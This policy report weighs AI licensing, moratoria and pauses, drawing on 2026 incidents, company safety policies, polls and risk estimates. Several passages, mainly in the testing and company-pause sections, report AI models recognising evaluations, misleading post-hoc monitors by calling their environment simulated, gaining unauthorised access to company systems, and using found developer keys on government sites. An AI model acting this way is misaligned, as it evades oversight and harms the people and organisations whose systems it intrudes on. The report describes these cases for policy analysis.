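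Testing has become harder because models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass the test and then behave differently in use.

Monitoring after release is also becoming harder. Developers commonly use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning and to block harmful steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, those that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos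 5 case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which therefore made their behaviour look less safe than it was. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The study doesn't settle what a model would do if it were trying to deceive its testers.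 Testers can also reduce suspicion. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models in it considered much less often that they might be in a test.

A regulator that relies on tests can therefore err in either direction. Supporters of approval rules reply that the regulator need not measure the danger. It can require the developer to submit a safety case and refuse approval if the argument fails. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already resembles a safety case. It breaks its conclusion into numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists reasons they might be wrong.

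Outsiders can find gaps in a company's argument that risk is low without knowing the true level of risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's earlier report, from February 2026, had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Anthropic's models had become too capable for the available tests, and the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In an updated review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

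Voluntary review is also slow and partly secret. On 5 November METR published its judgement of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A regulator with legal powers could demand this evidence and hold back a model during its review, though the public would still have trouble checking the regulator's reasons.

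Some dangers appear only once a model is in use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a new 24-hour review before wider internal use, and the most worrying behaviour emerged only after that review, during monitored use. The institute favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and requiring new authorisation as evidence comes in. A regulator using this system could correct an early mistake. The regulator would need access to models before internal use, which the draft SAFE AI Act provides.

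The claim that a regulator can separate dangerous models from safe ones in time is, taken literally, the weakest of the four. There is better evidence that a competent regulator can recognise an inadequate safety case. But refusing every inadequate case would also hold back some safe models, and the restriction's benefits would have to outweigh that loss.

### Whether the benefits are worth the delay

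The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman analysed this trade-off in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology can cause a disaster. If a disaster occurs, the damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

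Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, if the technology is dangerous, and 1 if it is safe. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is dangerous is therefore 0.35 / (0.35 + 1), or about 26%.

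Adopting a new technology is partly irreversible and waiting provides information, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large, faster technical progress can make slower adoption optimal, because a more productive technology also does more damage when it fails. Companies that ignore part of the damage adopt the technology too soon. A uniform tax on it helps but generally doesn't solve the problem, because the danger differs between sectors.

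The result depends on several assumptions. In the basic model, information arrives over time even if few people use the technology. If people learn mostly from use, slow adoption also slows learning. The model leaves out rival countries, which matter to anyone who fears losing to China. It also assumes that the danger comes from adoption, so it supports limits on using AI in high-risk sectors much more directly than limits on building it. It doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is.

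The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different advice in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. This would give society time to adapt. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

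They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may build or obtain powerful models. They expect such limits to be hard to enforce because knowledge of how to build models spreads. The limits would also leave society dependent on a few developers, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone at once. Defenders might lose access to the tools they need to find weaknesses before attackers do.

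The disagreement depends mainly on whether society could recover from the first serious failure. If it could, people would learn more from using AI broadly with good defences than from waiting, but otherwise resilience would come too late. The two works disagree less about limits on use, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect and accept slow adoption in safety-critical fields.

The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Isolating a test environment is an ordinary security practice that Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, and Anthropic believes it would have been enough to prevent the incidents. But the harm occurred during testing, so slow adoption by businesses did not protect the victims. On present evidence, the benefits of light restrictions such as reporting duties easily outweigh the burdens. The case for requiring approval before release depends on how likely one thinks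 an unrecoverable failure is, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

### A duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They say this is now a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environmental cases where states most often invoke it. They also cite the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them. In their view, the two together create a positive duty to reduce the risk from AI.

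The argument for restrictions requires only that the threat be credible. Druzin and colleagues note that most experts who warn of extinction don't call it probable. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The first step is the most contestable. Lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has long described precaution as an approach rather than a binding rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected more generally that regulation can create risks of its own. A rule that delays an AI-designed drug may also lead to deaths, and governments can't use precaution alone to decide which danger to avoid.

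Even if the duty exists, states have many ways to meet it. A government could claim that a reporting law like California's is enough. The argument is therefore more useful against complete inaction than in support of licences in particular.

### Capture, small firms and existing law

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI is a likely candidate because the companies hold most of the expertise and have offered to help write the rules. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and, on Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and pointed out that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

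The organisations that check AI companies can also be too close to them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

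The best reply is that these complaints describe voluntary oversight, in which the company chooses its reviewer and sets the terms. A statute can provide public funding for evaluators, forbid conflicts of interest and give evaluators powers that a developer cannot withdraw. The industry could still capture the regulator, especially if former employees of five companies made up most of its staff, but published criteria and court review would make capture easier to spot. This risk is a strong reason to distrust a bill that overrides state law, because states could not then step in if the federal agency were captured.

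Small firms object that compliance has fixed costs, so the same paperwork burdens a company of 20 people more than one of 5,000. The usual reply is that thresholds exempt them. On the chips in the earlier examples, reaching a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. California also uses a revenue test to exempt small firms from its heavier duties. The reply is weaker in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and there is no revenue test. A run that crosses it would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

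Thresholds also don't help small firms that build products on other companies' models. While a new model waits for approval, its developer may already be using it internally, and the small firm has to keep using the old one. A deadline for the regulator's decision would limit this disadvantage, and so would rules that cover internal use.

Other opponents say existing law is enough. Negligence, product liability, consumer protection and anti-hacking laws apply regardless of what technology caused the harm, and courts can use them without predicting which model will be dangerous. This is a good argument when it comes to most everyday harms, where a special AI statute may add little except more paperwork.

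The test incidents show some of the limits of existing law. The main American anti-hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and staff who believed their model was offline had no such intention. A victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to discover the intrusion, trace it to a developer and prove that the developer had been careless. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth case, which dated from January, and the company found it only in August. Even a successful lawsuit would come after the harm, and the prospect of paying damages would not fully deter a company from risking harm greater than its own value.

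## What a moratorium on AI is, and who has called for one

Licensing and liability rules let AI development continue while officials or courts decide what to allow. A moratorium stops the activity first. A full proposal has four parts:

- the activity that has to stop, such as training large models, releasing them or using them inside the company
- the parties who have to stop, from one company to every developer in the world
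- the trigger that starts the halt, which can be a date, an accident or a test result
- the condition for lifting the halt, which can be a date or a test that somebody applies

Many proposals leave at least one part unspecified. For example, a developer that agrees to stop building "dangerous AI" doesn't know which training run to cancel, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied.

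People also use "pause" for measures that are not moratoria, such as a ban, which has no built-in end. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Under a slowdown, the activity continues at a lower speed. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked AI companies to "pace the frontier" together, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) described the executives as calling for a "pause". But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

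In July, more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown without starting one (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*). They wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

A conditional promise to pause doesn't stop any work until the condition is met, and a delayed release only keeps a finished model from customers. For example, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

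### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call for a moratorium, an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose the halt.

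The letter was clear about who had to stop and when, but less clear about which training it covered. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a rival could not easily tell in advance whether its own next model would be more powerful. The letter also set a minimum pause of six months without a test for whether the new protocols were good enough.

No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter, and no government imposed one. Musk, who had signed it, launched xAI that summer. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so this was not an attempt to comply with it. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra and reported that it had beaten GPT-4 on most standard tests.

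Some of what the signatories wanted from the pause happened without one. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, and the British government held the first international AI safety summit in November. The letter probably helped put AI safety on politicians' agendas, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have drawn their attention anyway.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

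In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter, narrower statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. These two conditions make the prohibition a moratorium, although news reports described it as a ban.

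The signatories were unusually varied. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) named the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. SiliconANGLE (2025) also listed four other Nobel laureates, former members of Congress, three members of the European Parliament and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. According to People Matters, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, said the aim was "social permission for people to talk about it" and suggested international cooperation, perhaps modelled on treaties on nuclear weapons or biological research.

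Developers would find the statement harder to apply than the 2023 letter. It doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, and nobody can know before a training run whether the result will outperform humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A developer could sign, keep building larger models and maintain that none of them will be superintelligent. A law based on the statement would need a measurable limit instead, such as the compute cap in some draft treaties.

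### The calls of September 2026

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts made the broadest demand on 29 September 2026, calling for an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of "frontier AI". They define this as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. They ask governments to impose the halt and begin negotiating a binding agreement, companies to stop at once, and investors to pause their financing and disclose how much they have at stake. The count comes from the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, and most of the call's text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

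The halt would last until five conditions hold:

- independent assessors certify models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms
- companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- companies have a duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm, backed by criminal liability for executives
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of recursive self-improvement
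- strict controls cover critical sectors such as health and finance

Governments could do most of this by passing and enforcing laws, without waiting for scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe. Certification is the technical part, because there may be no known way yet to contain the strongest models. The fourth condition would leave a ban in place after the moratorium ended. Since the halt covers deployment and sale, it could take models already in use off the market if a regulator read "could cause severe or widespread harm" broadly. Neither of the Future of Life Institute's proposals would have removed existing models.

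World leaders asked for much less. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly opened, 22 leaders and ministers endorsed the text reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They called for compulsory testing before deployment, common standards, shared incident reports, and work towards an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold could therefore lead to a halt, but the proposal itself provides only for a meeting.

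UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls but asked for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Such a halt would let developers keep training models, as long as people kept control of the research.

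### Company pauses and promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was a fairly complete conditional moratorium, since it specified what would be paused, what would trigger the pause and what would end it, but it bound only one company.

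Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Semafor reported that more flexible responses replaced the old all-or-nothing trigger, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the company can now decide at its own discretion whether to continue. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which is still a conditional promise but now depends on the company's own belief.

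OpenAI has made a similar promise and has also halted training. The April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits it to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. OpenAI first halted training in July 2026, after its models attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face during a test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for caution, preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattack ability.

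The second halt came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case they found "developer keys" and used them to access Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. These were real but small moratoria, though OpenAI itself set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met it.

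On November 30, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge dataset. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and was not responding to an accident. The company may extend the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

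Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect on dangerous capabilities instead of on Anthropic's commercial position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the median postponement at two to three days, and thought the model slightly underestimated it. The postponement is so much shorter than the delay probably mostly because research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

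In the same modelling, repeatedly keeping new models out of AI research for a waiting period has a larger effect than delaying one run. If Anthropic applied its 14-day wait to each new model until AI had automated AI research, the median delay to that milestone would be about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would add about two months. These figures come from one group's model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland notes that the ranges around the medians are wide, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact numbers.

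Outsiders also have trouble telling a pause from an ordinary gap in the schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving its chips to later stages as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits for the whole industry. Downes (2026) quotes the post's two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

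OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 in one place and 1/9 in another, its perplexity over the two words is the geometric mean of 4 and 9, which is 6. A more capable model usually has a lower score. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) lists several problems. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that scores are hard to compare across companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculates its published scores on internal code, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI's post also doesn't specify a first threshold, timetable or enforcer. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a rule that required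 safeguards before each step could halt development, but only once someone sets a threshold.

| Call or measure | Activity halted | Who is bound | Trigger | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | Immediate | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not named | Immediate | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
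| Civil society call, September 2026 | Developing, deploying, selling and financing frontier AI | Companies and investors, under government orders | Immediate | Five conditions, mostly new laws |
| World leaders' call, September 2026 | None | Nobody | Capability thresholds, which would prompt a meeting | None |
| Anthropic's promise, 2023 to February 2026 | Developing and deploying more powerful models | Anthropic | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Safeguards catch up |
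| OpenAI's halt, September 2026 | Training its latest models | OpenAI | Incidents on government websites | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Pretraining its next model | Anthropic | The company's decision to raise its standard | At least six weeks |
| OpenAI's shared limits, November 2026 | Passing a capability threshold | Frontier developers that agree | A threshold with no number yet | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

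### Halts on data centres

The moratoria with the most legal force in the United States restrict data centre construction. A county board that receives an application for a data centre can stop issuing permits, often for six months or a year, while it rewrites its zoning rules. All four parts of such a moratorium are clear: it halts construction, binds any builder in the county, starts with the board's vote, and ends on a set date or when the new rules take effect.

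On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count. The measures restricted construction in various ways, and not all were moratoria. Opponents mostly cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so these votes are poor evidence of support for an AI pause.

The motives sometimes overlap. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres that power AI, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with the technology. A national halt would eventually limit training compute, whereas a local one mainly moves construction to another county or country, and developers can keep training on the chips they already have.

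### What the public supports

Polls have found that most American adults support a pause, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter, YouGov asked American adults whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One of its polls reached more than 20,000 people. Across several wordings, 58% to 61% were in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to about 2,400 adults that spring and estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

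Support looks higher when the question is about superhuman AI and makes its development conditional on safety. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% backed fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a moratorium and people who want a permanent ban, and the institute campaigns for the policy it asked about.

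Other poll questions don't use the word "pause". Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 and found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. This shows support for regulation that slows development somewhat, which even opponents of a moratorium could accept. On the broader question of how AI would affect their lives, 44% of Americans in a 2025 NBC News poll that People Matters cites expected it to make them better and 42% expected it to make them worse.

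All these polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have raised support. They also included few questions about the downsides of a pause. Respondents who favour one might change their minds if told that it would delay a medical treatment or that Chinese developers might not stop.

### What consensus and buy-in would require

The 2025 Statement would keep its prohibition in place until two conditions are met, but it defines neither. To apply the condition of "broad scientific consensus", someone would have to choose the scientists, the claim they must agree on and the share who must agree. If a law required 90 of a panel's 100 members to put the chance of losing control below 1%, for example, eleven members could keep the prohibition in force. A panel that included company researchers would have some members with a financial interest in lifting the prohibition, but a panel without them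 would lack many of the people who know the models best.

AI researchers are far from such an agreement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, which suggests that many expect things to go well while still seeing a serious risk of catastrophe.

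The prohibition would also make it hard for scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe. They usually reach such agreement after testing a technology, but no one would be allowed to build a superintelligence to test. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker models, whose results may not apply to superintelligence. If no such evidence could persuade a broad majority, the moratorium would in effect be a ban. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could at least report how far experts agree. In September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre.

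"Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum, a vote in parliament or something more deliberative. Polls are cheap, but a government could get very different answers by changing the question. In a September 2026 article in the magazine *Noema*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly. Organisers of such an assembly choose members of the public by lot so that they resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and advocates on each side, discuss the issue over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

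Ireland's abortion law shows how a citizens' assembly can lead to a binding decision. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge met from 2016, and in 2017 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament then called a binding referendum, in which a similar share, 66%, voted to remove the constitutional ban.

An assembly on superintelligence would also need a formal decision afterwards, and it would be harder to settle whose consent counts. If a model built in California could endanger people in Kenya, an American assembly could not consent for them. Organisers tried a global assembly in 2021, choosing 100 people from around the world to deliberate on climate change, but no government had agreed to follow their recommendations. Only governments with jurisdiction over the developers and their chips could enforce a prohibition, so in practice public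 buy-in would probably mean a vote in those countries' legislatures, with citizens elsewhere able to advise but not to decide.

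## The case for and against a moratorium

A legislature that had to vote on halting AI development would be judging an argument with four premises:

1. Continued development carries a substantial chance of catastrophe.
2. People would use the time gained to lower that chance.
3. The reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits delayed.
4. Governments can end the halt when it has done its work.

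Many opponents of a moratorium expect rivals to cheat, which would make the rest of the argument irrelevant. Assuming full compliance makes it possible to ask whether a moratorium would be worth having at all.

### How likely a catastrophe is

The best-known figures come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question about AI risk. Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% among those asked only about the next 100 years. It was 10% among those asked about the same outcomes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI.

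Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the figures are clearly rough. Wording mattered even more for dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but for automating every occupation, a very similar milestone, the date was 2116.

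According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey on AI because many of its questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. About 20,000 researchers were invited, but only about one in seven took part, and researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to answer.

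The survey's organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median answer to each of the three versions was 5% or 10%, and that every respondent also answered a similar question about "extremely bad outcomes". This is good evidence that no single wording produced the result. It doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint, which applies to every version.

Other groups give very different estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but most people who attend such a summit already think the risk is high.

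A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right about AI risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Superforecasters also have good records, and nobody has been able to score a forecast of human extinction.

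AI could also cause a catastrophe well short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

The surveys are poor measures of the size of the risk, but much better evidence that concern about extinction is common among people who build AI, so a government can't dismiss that concern as a fringe view. How high the risk must be to justify a halt depends on how much the halt would reduce it.

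### Whether safety research needs newer models

Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

Belrose points to the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They relied on theory and toy experiments, much of which Belrose considers irrelevant or misleading today. More useful methods came from work on large models, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made models both safer and more capable. If most alignment advances also improve capabilities, a government would struggle to stop capabilities research without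 also stopping alignment research.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, defended delay on the grounds that even one extra year gives safety researchers more time to work and gives governments that can't cooperate now a chance to do so later. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020. But Grace acknowledged that safety research may be more effective when advanced systems are available to study. If only a limited delay is possible, it might be better to save it until then. She knew of no decisive analysis either way.

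Belrose's objection is weaker now than in 2023. Today's models have gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems and often suspect that they are being tested. Researchers could study these problems for years without a larger model. But many of them appeared only because developers kept building new models, so a pause in 2023 would have delayed their discovery as well as the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed recent version of the argument for waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects moderate safety progress until developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. Researchers could then examine it, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with their work. He expects safety progress at that stage to be very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. A pause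 would therefore do the most good after developers build such a system and before they deploy it widely.

This schedule is a set of assumptions, and it depends on researchers containing the system while they study it, which developers failed to do in the testing incidents of 2026. A late pause might provide the most useful information, but people would have to control the most dangerous system throughout.

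Extra time also helps only if researchers can do useful work with it. Belrose expects that governments enforcing a pause would make safety researchers seek approval for experiments that might improve capabilities, which could slow their work substantially. Exempting safety experiments would avoid some of this delay, but someone would have to decide which experiments qualify.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

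During a halt on training, engineers could keep designing better chips and researchers could keep finding better algorithms. Once the halt ended, developers could use this stock of unused improvements, called an overhang, all at once. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the 2023 debate, describes the objection that a pause replaces gradual progress with sudden progress, which leaves less opportunity to find and fix problems in weaker systems.

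Belrose assumes that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers could buy only about 15% more for the same money after six months and 74% more after two years, but 16 times as much after ten years.

Better algorithms could add much more, a further eightfold gain in two years at the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Combined with the better chips, that would be about a fourteenfold increase. The real figure would probably be lower, since researchers develop some algorithms through large training runs that the halt would forbid. A halt might also reduce investment in AI chips, though companies would still need chips to run existing models.

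Governments could limit the jump by lifting the halt in steps, allowing larger training runs only after tests on smaller ones. Belrose replies that hardware would still become available faster than it would have without a pause, and doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule. Governments could also halt chip research, but Belrose considers that politically much harder because the same chips have many other uses.

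The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a ten-year pause that covers only training, but a weak one to a pause of a few months. Bostrom adds that during the longer pause, chips could improve enough for people to run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

### The break-even sum

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, while a failed one would kill everyone. If it were delayed by a year, 60 million people would die who could have been saved, or 0.73% of those now alive. The delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.7 percentage points.

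If the risk is 10% today, a one-year halt has to reduce it to about 9.3% to break even. If the risk is only 0.38%, as the median superforecaster thought, a one-year halt can't break even under these assumptions, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives than would be lost to the delay. At that level of risk, a halt could be justified for six months at most.

| Assumption | Fall in risk needed to justify a one-year halt |
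|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents all deaths at once | 0.73 percentage points |
| It prevents only half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| Its benefits arrive evenly over 20 years, and later deaths count 3% less per year | 0.54 points |
| Extinction also costs 100 billion future lives | 0.06 points |

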